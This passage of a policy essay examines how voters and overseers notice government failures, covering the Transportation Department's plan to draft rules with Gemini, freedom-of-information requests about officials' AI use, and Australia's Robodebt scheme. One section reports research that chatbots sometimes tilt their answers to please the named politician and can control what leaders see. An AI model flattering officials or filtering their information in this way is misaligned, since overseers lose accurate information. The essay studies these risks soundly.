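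But the shortcut works only where the parties regularly take opposite sides, as they do on taxes and welfare. Coggins and colleagues argue that Democratic and Republican governments make much the same decisions on subjects such as space travel, science funding and national park management, so people have no party signal to follow and the model doesn't apply.

Either version of the thermostat would miss a change in how an agency works. Soroka and Wlezien measure policy by budgets, so their measure doesn't change if an office keeps its budget and replaces its caseworkers with software. If voters infer policy from the party in power, they won't notice a change that both parties would have made, and they may react to a change that never happened. The thermostat also measures only whether people want more or less of something, so a voter's support for more spending on child protection doesn't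 indicate whether the state has been breaking the law.

### Rewarding and punishing results

Retrospective voters don't have to follow policy, because they judge a government by what happened under it. It is hard, though, to decide which results to credit or blame it for. A president can't cause a hurricane but can spend money on flood control before one or on relief afterwards. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested how voters respond by comparing federal disaster spending in American counties with the vote in each presidential election from 1988 to 2004.

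Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When a county's relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even though each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within the next four-year term and an estimated $15 over its whole life. Government spending matched what voters rewarded, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

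Healy and Malhotra looked for the reason voters ignored spending on disaster prevention. Voters might not know which president to thank for a levee that took ten years to build, but they also ignored projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Bigger projects didn't win more votes than small ones either. The best explanation they found was that only relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, affected how people voted, while money for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. They couldn't test the role of the press because they had no measure of news coverage.

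People may value preparedness more than these findings about votes suggest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research from 2022, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. That support can exist without affecting how people vote, because someone who tells a pollster that flood defences matter may not know whether her county got any, and so can't vote on it.

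Preventing failures in government software has the same problem. If an agency prepares by testing a benefits system for a year before switching it on, no claimant will ever learn which errors the testing caught. Voters are more likely to notice relief, such as the compensation cheques an agency sends out after skipping the testing.

Healy and Malhotra also found that the damage itself, such as lost houses and crops, had on average no significant effect on the vote for the president's party. Christopher Berry and William Howell, whose research they cite, found that voters turned against school board members when test scores fell, but only when the media had made education a prominent subject. Harm may therefore go unpunished partly because the media give it little attention.

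### Sharks, blame and the 1916 election

Voters sometimes punish a government for something it didn't do. In the most famous case, sharks killed four people on or near the New Jersey shore in the summer of 1916. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels reported that the attacks lowered Woodrow Wilson's vote by about three percentage points in the four beach counties when he ran for re-election that November. They concluded that voters punish incumbents for pain whether or not the incumbents could have prevented it.

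Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, the president's party did half a point worse in a county where an attack happened, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. They also applied Achen and Bartels's method to nearly 600 combinations of state and election in which no shark had attacked anyone. The method should find a statistically significant effect in about 5% of such cases, but it found one in 27%, because coastal counties often vote differently from inland ones for reasons unrelated to sharks.

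Achen and Bartels replied in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018) that Fowler and Hall never said what else could have shifted the Jersey Shore vote in 1916. This is a weak defence, because if coastal counties often swing for other reasons, a three-point gap in one year is poor evidence that sharks caused it, even if nobody can name the real cause. Researchers still disagree, and *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) returned to the 1916 election.

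In their reply, Achen and Bartels explain why most shark attacks wouldn't affect an election. They say 1916 was different in three ways. Shore resorts stood three-quarters empty at the height of the season, so many people lost money. Scientists had believed that sharks didn't attack people unprovoked, so the deaths were shocking and made news even abroad. And people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. Achen and Bartels add that suffering is unlikely to affect an election unless politicians or organised groups turn it into a political issue. In two other historical cases they studied, nobody blamed the incumbents and voters didn't punish them.

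The two sides disagree about New Jersey in 1916 but agree that an ordinary shark attack doesn't reduce a president's vote. This is mildly reassuring about voters' good sense but less so about oversight, because real government failures can also lack publicity and an obvious person to blame.

### Tracing an effect to a decision

In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), Arnold set out three conditions for traceability, all of which must hold before voters can blame a politician for an effect. Voters must perceive the effect, be able to identify a government action that could have caused it, and be able to see what that politician contributed to the action.

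A hospital closure can meet all of them. Patients find the doors locked, the state has published a closure order, and the legislators who voted for it are on record. Arnold's later newspaper data are consistent with this: local papers reliably covered members of Congress who were trying to save a hospital or a military base. If the state instead cuts the hospital's staff by 2% a year for ten years, patients wait a little longer each year, but nobody votes on the longer waits.

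Arnold thought people were more likely to notice an effect if it was large, if it came soon after the decision, if it hit many people who lived near each other, and if somebody had a reason to point it out. He also thought politicians understood this and designed policies accordingly. A legislature that expects voters to object to a cut can phase it in slowly, bury it in a larger bill or leave the details to an agency.

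Hamel's comparison of the two New Deal job programmes fits Arnold's theory, though the disaster results suggest the conditions may be necessary but not sufficient. Federal flood projects that a president started and finished in one term met the second condition and arguably the third, but they still won no votes, probably because hardly anyone could perceive the floods they prevented.

### Five features of a noticeable failure

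Together, this research suggests that five features make a government failure noticeable. The table applies them to one failure, a government's neglect of its flood defences, in a dry year and after a flood.

| Feature | Question to ask | Dry year | After a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Does the harm come all at once, so that people can compare before and after? | No | Yes |
| Personal | Do particular people lose money, a service or their safety? | Not yet | Yes |
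| Visible | Can people who were not harmed see it or hear about it? | Only if they read engineers' reports | Yes |
| Attributable | Can people name the decision and who made it? | Nobody is asking | Partly, if several governments cut the budget |
| Taken up by rivals | Does an opposing politician gain by raising it? | Rarely | Usually |

The neglect is the same in both columns, but in the dry year officials could still repair the flood defences cheaply. The features measure how easily people notice a failure, which can differ greatly from how serious it is or how easy it would be to fix. The television crime wave of the 1990s was easy to notice, although crime wasn't rising.

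The evidence is better for some features than for others. Healy and Malhotra's results on direct payments support the second feature, though they concern money people received, and people may react differently to money they lose. Suddenness has the weakest support. The asbestos workers fit it well, since they took their slow illness for granted. But Achen and Bartels also studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century and found that voters punished the president's party for them most of the time, even though droughts build up slowly.

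The finding with the broadest support is that the public reacts mainly to matters that politicians or organised groups are already fighting over. Zaller, Bennett, Coggins and colleagues, and Achen and Bartels all report this, although Zaller and Bennett disagree about what the news should do. Rivals in these fights can also supply some of the attention-drawing features that a failure lacks. They can find one family that a slow decline has ruined, put a date on the story, and name the minister responsible.

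Someone will sound the alarm only if doing so hurts her opponents more than her own side. Bennett's example is the lack of competition in most congressional elections. In 2000 an analyst of congressional races told the New York Times that 94% of incumbents win. This lack of competition could make a dramatic news story, but most incumbents and many interest groups benefit from it, so they have little reason to sound the alarm. A faulty AI system that one party bought and the other kept running would give both parties the same reason to keep quiet.

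## When AI takes over officials' work without visible change

According to Premise 3, people get few signals when AI takes over officials' work, and misconduct produces signals only sometimes. The US Transportation Department's plan to draft regulations with AI is a good test of the first claim. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, and enough is known about the plan to show who noticed it and how.

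### A draft rule in twenty minutes

In December 2025, more than 100 of the department's staff, including division heads, senior lawyers and rule writers, attended a demonstration of its version of Google's Gemini. ProPublica reconstructed the event from attendees' accounts. The presenter asked the audience for a subject the department might need a rule on and typed some keywords into Gemini. It produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency explains a planned regulation and invites the public to comment. One staff member recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing.

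According to one attendee, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Staff would do the rest, which another employee took to mean proofreading. The presenter was not very worried about false statements in the drafts, because staff would catch them. A third person remembered him dismissing most of a preamble, where an agency gives its reasons, as "word salad".

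The attraction was speed, since a complex regulation can take months or years to write. At a meeting in January 2026, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a goal of 30 days from the first idea to a draft ready for White House review. He said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft out of Gemini. According to notes of the meeting, he wanted rules that were "good enough", not necessarily very good.

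It is unclear how far the plan has gone. A staff member who had attended a briefing on the plan said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Zerzan said the department was the first agency fully equipped to draft rules this way, but two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one of them dismissed the claim as marketing.

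The public learned of the plan from ProPublica in late January 2026. Six staff members had talked to its reporter anonymously because they had no permission to speak, and ProPublica had seen internal records, including the meeting notes. The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment.

Outsiders have learned little about the plan since. In May, *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, still relied on ProPublica for every fact about the plan. Public Citizen opposes the use of AI in rulemaking, so it had good reason to look for more.

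An AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) lets staff use AI wherever it is appropriate and lawful, and requires the department to list its uses in a public inventory. When AI contributes to a final action document, "a qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. The wording leaves open whether this covers a proposed rule, which is not final. The policy sets no minimum time for this review and does not require a published rule to state whether AI drafted it. The document is headed 26 August, but its effective date is left as "July XX".

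### What a reader of the rule could have noticed

Department staff and ordinary readers were in very different positions to notice the change, as the five features of a noticeable failure show.

| Feature | For staff at the demonstration | For someone reading a rule drafted this way |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes, a presenter announced the change in one afternoon | No, the rule has the same format as earlier ones |
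| Personal | Yes, writers would become proofreaders | Not unless the rule harms them, perhaps years later |
| Visible | Yes, they watched Gemini produce a draft | No |
| Attributable | Yes, they knew which officials were promoting it | They can blame the department for the rule, but have no reason to blame the software |
| Taken up by rivals | Some objected, but could not do so publicly | Only after a press report had alerted opponents |

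A careful reader might still detect the substitution from the text, but mostly when the software has done the work badly. A citation to a court case that does not exist would be a strong clue, but human drafters make mistakes too, and the proofreaders' job is to remove errors that would reveal the use of software. Skerry thinks proper checking would probably take longer than having experts do the work themselves, because the checkers must also find what the software left out. This argument gets weaker as models improve, but readers also become less likely to find a mistake.

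Someone who counted the department's rules without reading them might notice that it was publishing many more than before, and Zerzan did talk of "flooding the zone". But a new administration with many regulations to change could produce the same jump with ordinary staff. AI-detection software wouldn't settle much either, because an official can choose every requirement in a rule and use AI only for the wording, or let AI suggest the requirements and then rewrite the text by hand.

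The American tariffs of April 2025 show how far outsiders can get in tracing a government decision to AI under unusually good conditions. Some of the rates looked bizarre, so observers worked backwards from the published numbers to a formula. They found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes this episode and concedes that nobody can prove the administration got the formula from a chatbot. A paragraph about pipeline inspections would be harder to trace, because it lacks the tariffs' checkable numbers and worldwide attention.

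A reader who suspects that an agency used AI on a proposed rule can ask the agency. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher recommends asking in the public comments on the rule. His organisation, Governing for Impact, sent the federal personnel office a comment in 2025 asking whether it had used AI and, if so, which product, what prompts staff had typed, what the AI had produced, and how staff had used and checked the output. American law already requires agencies to disclose the important data and assumptions behind a rule. Ascher admits it isn't obvious that this requirement covers every use of AI, but he thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to a comment that makes a legal or policy case for disclosure.

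### Asking for the records

Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders demand documents that a government has not published, but requests about AI have had mixed results. In the best-known success, New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. The seven prompts were harmless. He had asked, for instance, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. When others asked for broader lists of prompts, the government rejected their requests as "vexatious", AlgorithmWatch reports.

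AlgorithmWatch tried the same in Germany, asking for the prompts that the chancellor and two ministers had written in their official capacities. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his role as minister. But Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts, asking for extra ideas and going back and forth four or five times. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, and the chancellery's reply was overdue.

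Both of Wildberger's statements could be true if he regards thinking as a private activity. AlgorithmWatch doubts that a digital minister's thinking can be separated from his job, and that seems right. A definition of official use that leaves out a minister's use of AI to work out what he believes would miss the most important use.

Politicians reveal more when they volunteer the information. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a pension bill and marvelled that it even suggested specific wording. He didn't name the tool, and voters couldn't tell from the speech whether any of its wording ended up in the law.

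American groups seeking information about how agencies use AI have had to sue or wait. Student Defense (2025), a legal group that represents students, sued the Education Department over its alleged use of AI to review and answer public comments. Student Defense (2026) sued again the following June because the department had not responded to five requests for records, some of them about AI in rulemaking. The Veterans Affairs department released records that, according to Democracy Forward, another legal group, confirm it uses AI to pick out guidance documents for repeal, but it has not disclosed which tools it uses or how staff prompt them. The housing department has not commented on whether it deployed SweetREX, a deregulation tool that a member of the cost-cutting team DOGE created and pitched to it, according to Public Citizen.

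These requests came from organisations that already suspected something and had lawyers or reporters to pursue it. The law on access to records helps people who know what to ask for, and people who haven't noticed that AI has taken over an official's work don't know to ask about it.

### Officials as witnesses

Somebody inside the department noticed what no outsider could have. Its staff knew how long a rule normally takes and what goes into one.

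Officials can leak what they see, as the six staff members did. They can refuse an instruction, or carry it out slowly while they raise objections. They can also testify to a legislature or a court, or talk to a reporter, particularly once they've left. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, criticised the plan under his own name, comparing it to giving the work to a high-school intern. He had left the previous August, before the plan was under way.

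Replacing officials with software therefore removes people who might have raised the alarm about it. Suppose each person who knows about a questionable plan has a 2% chance of telling a reporter, and each decides independently. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If ten know, it is about 18%. The true chances are unknown and people influence each other, but a leak is clearly more likely when more people know. The Transportation Department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff in the year before the story broke, including more than 100 lawyers.

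A switch to AI probably has more witnesses while it is happening than at any later time. In December 2025 the department's rule writers could still compare the old way with the new, and some had decades of experience to lose. In ten years, if the plan succeeds, their successors may never have written a rule without AI, and they would have no reason to report as news what they had done since their first day. Because the plan came to light quickly, oversight may look stronger than it is. The case shows that insiders will report a controversial change while it is happening, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone will report what the software does afterwards.

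Officials are unreliable witnesses in other ways. They have careers to protect and sometimes share responsibility for what went wrong. Where staff use AI without permission, as many do in French local authorities, the people best placed to report that AI is doing officials' work are the ones using it. A reporter who hears only from staff whose jobs are at risk may also get a one-sided story, although in this case the meeting notes supported their account.

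An official who might speak out has to consider the risk of being dismissed. In February 2026 the US government finalised a rule that allows it to move about 50,000 federal employees, or 2% of the workforce, into a category in which agencies can dismiss them quickly. Ascher's organisation had asked its questions about this rule. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that opposed it, points out that the grounds for removal include "subversion of presidential directives". OPM, the federal personnel office, replies that the rule preserves protections for whistleblowers, prohibits loyalty tests and makes senior officials accountable for results. But those protections might not help an official who leaks a lawful plan because they consider it reckless. There is also a democratic argument for making officials easier to dismiss, since voters elect the president and not the staff who can frustrate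 his policies. However, giving a president this power to overcome obstruction also makes it riskier for officials to raise the alarm.

### Who controls what leaders see

Leaders also depend on officials for information, so replacing officials with AI could weaken oversight from the top. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares AI systems to the ministers and courtiers of imperial China. Emperors had the right to decide everything but couldn't read every report from a huge territory. Real power shifted to whoever controlled the paperwork, even though nobody took the throne. Niu calls this a "verification gap", in which checking what reaches the ruler takes more effort than accepting it.

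Niu gives an example from the Tang dynasty. After a rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the regular civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time the eunuchs gained authority to put some reports first and delay others. Without forging anything, they could decide which of the empire's problems the emperor saw first.

A modern leader who relies on AI can face the same problem at two points. A system that searches an agency's files determines which documents the leader reads, and a system that writes the first draft determines which options the leader considers. A polished draft is easy to approve, but reconstructing the evidence behind it takes days. A proofreader at the Transportation Department can see what Gemini wrote, but would have to do much of the original research to discover an exemption it missed. Santoro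 objects to relying on a final human check because someone has already made the important choices by then, and that objection applies to ministers as much as to clerks.

Niu also worries that AI systems, like courtiers, tend to please. In small tests, AlgorithmWatch asked chatbots which policy position the evidence most strongly supported, and named the politician the answer was for. In one test, replacing a prominent Social Democrat with a prominent Christian Democrat reversed the answer. Other tests found no such effect, so the results show only that this can happen. If a minister's staff add "this is for the minister" to every prompt, he could get evidence that supports his existing views, and might take it as confirmation.

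Niu looks for evidence that failures become less visible by comparing counts of publicly recorded AI failures across countries between 2016 and 2024. Countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer recorded failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu interprets this to mean that competent administrations absorb errors internally before outsiders hear of them.

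The data can't confirm that. A country with 100 failures, of which 10 become public, has the same public record as a country with only 10 failures, all of them public. Better-run governments may simply make fewer mistakes. Niu presents the comparison as a test of plausibility and does not claim it measures safety. The comparison does show that outsiders should be careful about treating a clean public record as good news.

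### A state that needs its citizens less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry from one department to the whole state. They give two reasons why governments serve their people. Citizens influence government directly, by voting and complaining. Governments also need citizens to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, so a government that treats its people too badly damages itself. They suspect that the second influence may be stronger, and that people underestimate it because every state so far has depended on its citizens.

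AI could reduce that need in several areas at once. If AI systems produce most of the economy's output, the state can tax them instead of wages. If they do the work of police and soldiers, the government no longer depends on people who are "capable of questioning or refusing orders". If they draft and interpret the law, citizens may not be able to follow it without AI of their own. No one has to plan this, because each ministry adopts AI for its own reasons, such as lower cost, greater speed, or its use by rival countries.

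The nearest existing parallel is the "rentier state", a country that lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its people. Such governments tend to pay less attention to citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI revenue to have a similar effect, so that elections continue but their results matter less and less.

Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and it remains one despite its enormous oil revenue. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people. But the example doesn't entirely answer the argument, because Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to staff its ministries, courts and police. Removing those forms of dependence too would be new.

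The argument is a forecast, and the Transportation Department, which still has some 53,000 employees, is far from fulfilling it. Elected politicians would still need votes even if the state needed nothing else from voters, but votes check a government only if voters know what they're voting on. Officials who refuse orders or leak information help voters find out, so the part of the argument about officials already applies.

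Kulveit and colleagues also concede that a state run by AI could bring large benefits, such as less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. These benefits make the change harder to notice, because a claimant who gets a correct decision in two days instead of two months has no reason to complain.

### Logs instead of witnesses

Software's great advantage over officials is that it can record everything it does. Nobody can replay the conversation in which two lawyers settled on an exemption, but an agency can keep every prompt and every draft. These records aren't distorted by forgetting or by loyalty to a colleague, as an official's account can be. When DOGE staff used ChatGPT to judge humanities grants, the lawsuit over the cancelled grants let outsiders see the method in a way they can seldom see a meeting. Caputo's proposed dossier on every government system also builds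 on this ability to keep records.

This works only if the agency keeps the records. Under the Transportation Department's policy, the system automatically deletes generative AI prompts and outputs after 7 days. If the department meets its target of 30 days from idea to draft, it will have deleted the prompts from the first three weeks by the time the draft goes to White House review. It will probably have deleted the rest before anyone outside can read the proposal.

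There is an exception for official records, which staff must move out of the AI tool and into an archive where the usual federal record-keeping rules apply. So the draft that officials circulate should survive, but the prompt that produced it will survive only if an employee thinks it counts as a record. The department could presumably store text for years at little cost, so the 7-day limit is a choice it could reverse.

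Even complete logs would not fully replace witnesses. Someone has to know that a log exists, ask for it and win any dispute over access, whereas an official can call a reporter unprompted. Officials are more useful at the start of oversight, and logs are most useful later, when an investigator already knows of a problem and wants to trace it.

### What people want and what they know

Most citizens might not mind any of this. They may care how good a service is and not who or what provides it. If so, an unnoticed switch to AI that improves the service harms nobody. Polls and experiments give some support to this view, but they also show that people care about control.

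*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by the research centre AP-NORC in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was too fast (76% to 54%), but the two parties' supporters gave similar answers about human control. When asked which party they trusted more on AI, 39% said neither could do a good job, far more than chose either party.

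A drawback of this agreement is that it gives people no party signal of the kind Coggins and colleagues described. An agency also learns little about rulemaking from people's wish to keep AI under human control. Zerzan could reasonably answer that a human signs every rule, but a respondent who wanted humans to write the rules could reasonably be dissatisfied with that answer.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react when they learn that a government uses AI. They recruited participants in Britain through the online panel Prolific, matched to the population by sex, age and politics, and analysed the answers of 1,198 of them. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing people on bail, and for each one saw one of five versions at random. After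 each description, they rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control, for example by agreeing that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

| Version of the description | Felt loss of control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Human officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does routine work and brings benefits | about 4.5 |
| The same benefits, but the state comes to depend on AI | 5.43 |
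| The same benefits, but people may be unable to challenge decisions | 5.36 |
| The same benefits, but nobody can see how the AI decides | 5.43 |

Trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 when people read only about the benefits of AI, but the same description made them feel less in control. Mentioning any one of the three risks alongside the benefits pushed trust below the level for human officials, and between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success", in which early improvements win support for more AI but the public turns against it once the drawbacks become clear.

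The experiment measured people's reactions right after they read a paragraph, and the risk paragraphs were meant to make them think about risk. The participants knew the scenarios were hypothetical, or found out at the end. Their feelings may fade within days, and an online panel may not react like the whole country.

A more basic difference between the experiment and the Transportation Department's plan is that the participants were told about the AI. A person who reads a federal rule without knowing that Gemini drafted it is like a participant who saw the first version, in which human officials do the work. Her trust and sense of control reflect an outdated belief about government. "Failure by success" depends on people finding out at some point, and Wuttke and colleagues note that direct experience of AI in public services is still rare.

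Polls on AI should therefore not reassure anyone about oversight. A person can hold a firm opinion on AI without knowing of any government office that uses it, much as the callers to the New York State Senate had firm opinions about a vote it was never going to hold. Asking people whether their government uses AI would not help much either, because "yes" would be correct in almost every OECD country, and someone could give that answer after reading one headline about chatbots.

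A proper test of awareness would have to cover particular decisions. Researchers could ask people who had received letters from an agency whether AI or staff had drafted them, then check the answers against the agency's files. The sample would need both kinds of letter. If half were AI-drafted, people who suspect AI everywhere would be right 50% of the time, the same as people who had never considered AI and assumed that a human wrote every letter.

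## When automated decisions harm people: who raises the alarm and whether it works

The Transportation Department's plan has not yet harmed any member of the public, as far as outsiders know, so only the department's own staff had much reason to complain. Misconduct usually hurts somebody, which should make it easier to notice, but according to Premise 3, people only sometimes see signs of it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, mostly based on a calculation the law did not allow. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, so it is unusually clear who knew what at each stage.

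### How averaging produced false debts

Two departments were involved. Human Services ran Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, and Social Services was responsible for benefits law and policy.

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the more they earn, the less benefit they get for that fortnight. The tax office had less detailed records, often just the total an employer had paid someone in a year. Officials were comparing the two sets of records long before Robodebt. They found about 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked most serious, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*.

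Robodebt took most of the staff out of this process. The system sent people a letter asking them to explain the mismatch online. If someone didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be five years old, the system divided their total pay evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as their earnings for each one.

Suppose a student earns $1,500 a fortnight from July to December, then stops work and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight from January to June. (Sums here and in the rest of the Australian story are in Australian dollars.) Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $400 a fortnight. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing while on benefit.

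| January to June | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $750 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $425 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $175 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,275 |

With the 10% penalty that the system could add, she gets a bill for $2,502.50 and owes nothing.

In a very similar case, Deanna Amato describes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* how she worked full-time for half the financial year and then claimed a student benefit. Centrelink said she owed just over $3,200 plus the penalty, and she found out only when the government took her tax refund of about $1,700. When Centrelink finally got her employers' records, it cut the debt to $1.48.

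Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Whiteford (2021) points out in *Debt by design* that the benefit rules encouraged people to take part-time and irregular work, and that about half of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods. The method was therefore used most often on people with irregular pay, for whom it was least reliable.

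### 2014 to 2016: warnings from inside

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law, which counts what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Human Services also compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which condenses the Royal Commission's findings.

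In February 2015 officials sent the proposal to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, and told him it would need a change in the law. The paper that went to a cabinet committee the next month did not mention averaging. It said that the way the government assessed income would not change. The committee approved the proposal, and the May budget included expected savings of $1.7 billion over five years.

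By then officials in both departments knew of the legal problem, but ministers who relied on the cabinet paper did not. The commission concluded that the pressure to find savings had made officials reluctant to deliver bad news. In a pilot that year, about 60% of people did not respond when the department tried to contact them, so the system would average most people's income by default. Officials drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of Human Services but did not send it.

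Staff who handled the cases also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took her concerns to her supervisor and then to more senior managers in 2016. In January 2017 she emailed the head of the department, and the commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns. Taylor noticed the fault as early as anyone could have expected, but she was reporting it to the people running the scheme.

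### December 2016 to June 2017: the public notices

The online system went into full use in September 2016, and Centrelink began sending 20,000 letters a week. By December the press and social media were full of accounts from people with plainly false debts, some of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister and identified averaging as a cause. In January campaigners set up a website, Not My Debt, where more than 1,200 people told their stories.

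So the public noticed the harm within about three months, much faster than Premise 3 suggests. The government changed some of what people were complaining about by rewriting the letters, adding a manual step before averaging and, from February to August 2017, suspending averaging for some people who had already received letters. But it kept the averaging method. Human Services falsely insisted that it had not changed how it assessed income. The human services minister used information about individual recipients in the media, which the commission called an abuse of his power.

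The complaints also led to an official investigation. A former senior official in the Ombudsman's office told the commission that social security complaints to the office almost doubled between October and December 2016, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a 'red flag' for watchdog* (2023). In his report the following April, Glenn criticised the confusing letters, the website and the lack of help, but he was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. Almost any average would meet that standard. The student's $750 a fortnight was correctly calculated from her yearly total, but it was wrong for every fortnight she claimed for.

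Officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigators. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice. When the investigators pressed for it, the department sent it with newer advice that defended averaging as a last resort, and explained that Human Services had since adjusted the proposal to meet the lawyers' concerns. The commission found this explanation untrue. The Ombudsman's report did not question whether averaging was lawful. Ministers then cited it as proof that averaging was lawful when responding to the public complaints that had prompted the investigation.

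A Senate committee was more critical in June 2017. It reported that at least 200,000 people had been affected by March and that the government had shifted the work of checking income onto them. Government members of the committee dissented, and ministers cited the Ombudsman's report in response to its findings.

### 2017 to 2019: rulings that stayed private

People could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, to cancel a debt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove that a debt existed. He made five such rulings that year. *Robodebt* (Whiteford, 2021) cites a Guardian report of 76 other cases in which the tribunal had set debts aside.

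Human Services followed these rulings in each case, ignored them in all others and did not appeal. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions. The tribunal did not publish first-level rulings, so the next claimant, and often the next tribunal member, had no way to learn of them. Claimants who won had little reason to keep fighting, which made the scheme slightly easier to continue.

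More lawyers reached Carney's conclusion. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department paid for the opinion but never had it finalised or acted on it. In early 2019 a new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, planned to discuss the legality of averaging in a follow-up report, but he removed the section after the new head of Human Services told him that the legal position was "not uncertain". On 3 April the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced he was pleased with the "significant progress" the department had made. A week earlier, the government's own solicitors had advised Human Services that averaging could not establish that a debt existed in the case they were examining.

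The coalition government that had created the scheme won re-election on 18 May 2019, with Morrison now prime minister. The false debts had been national news for two and a half years, but we can't tell how many votes they cost him. About 381,000 people eventually got refunds, equal to roughly 2% of the 16.4 million enrolled voters, and many of them did not yet know at the election that their debts were unlawful. The opposition had not given other voters a clear choice either. It had called for the government to suspend the scheme, but did not call for the government to drop it until July, after the election.

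In the end, two former students and their legal aid lawyers stopped robodebt. Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court in February 2019 over a debt of more than $3,700. Centrelink accepted her original figures, which wiped out the debt, and the government argued that there was nothing left for a judge to decide. Amato sued in June. Centrelink dropped her debt too but refused to pay interest on the money it had taken, so her case could continue.

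In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. Eight days later the court declared, with the government's agreement, that Amato's debt had no valid basis.

### Who paid, and who answered for it

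In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to some 381,000 people and cancel $1.751 billion in debts, according to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal* lists $751 million in repayments, $112 million in interest and a second settlement of $475 million in September 2025. The scheme cost about $565 million more than it saved. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme who had died by suicide.

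The fullest account of the misconduct came only after voters changed the government in May 2022. The new government set up the Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023. Its 57 recommendations include explaining automated decisions in plain language, publishing important first-level tribunal rulings and giving officials a legal duty to help the Ombudsman (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

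The commission also referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 while preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. The anti-corruption body referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

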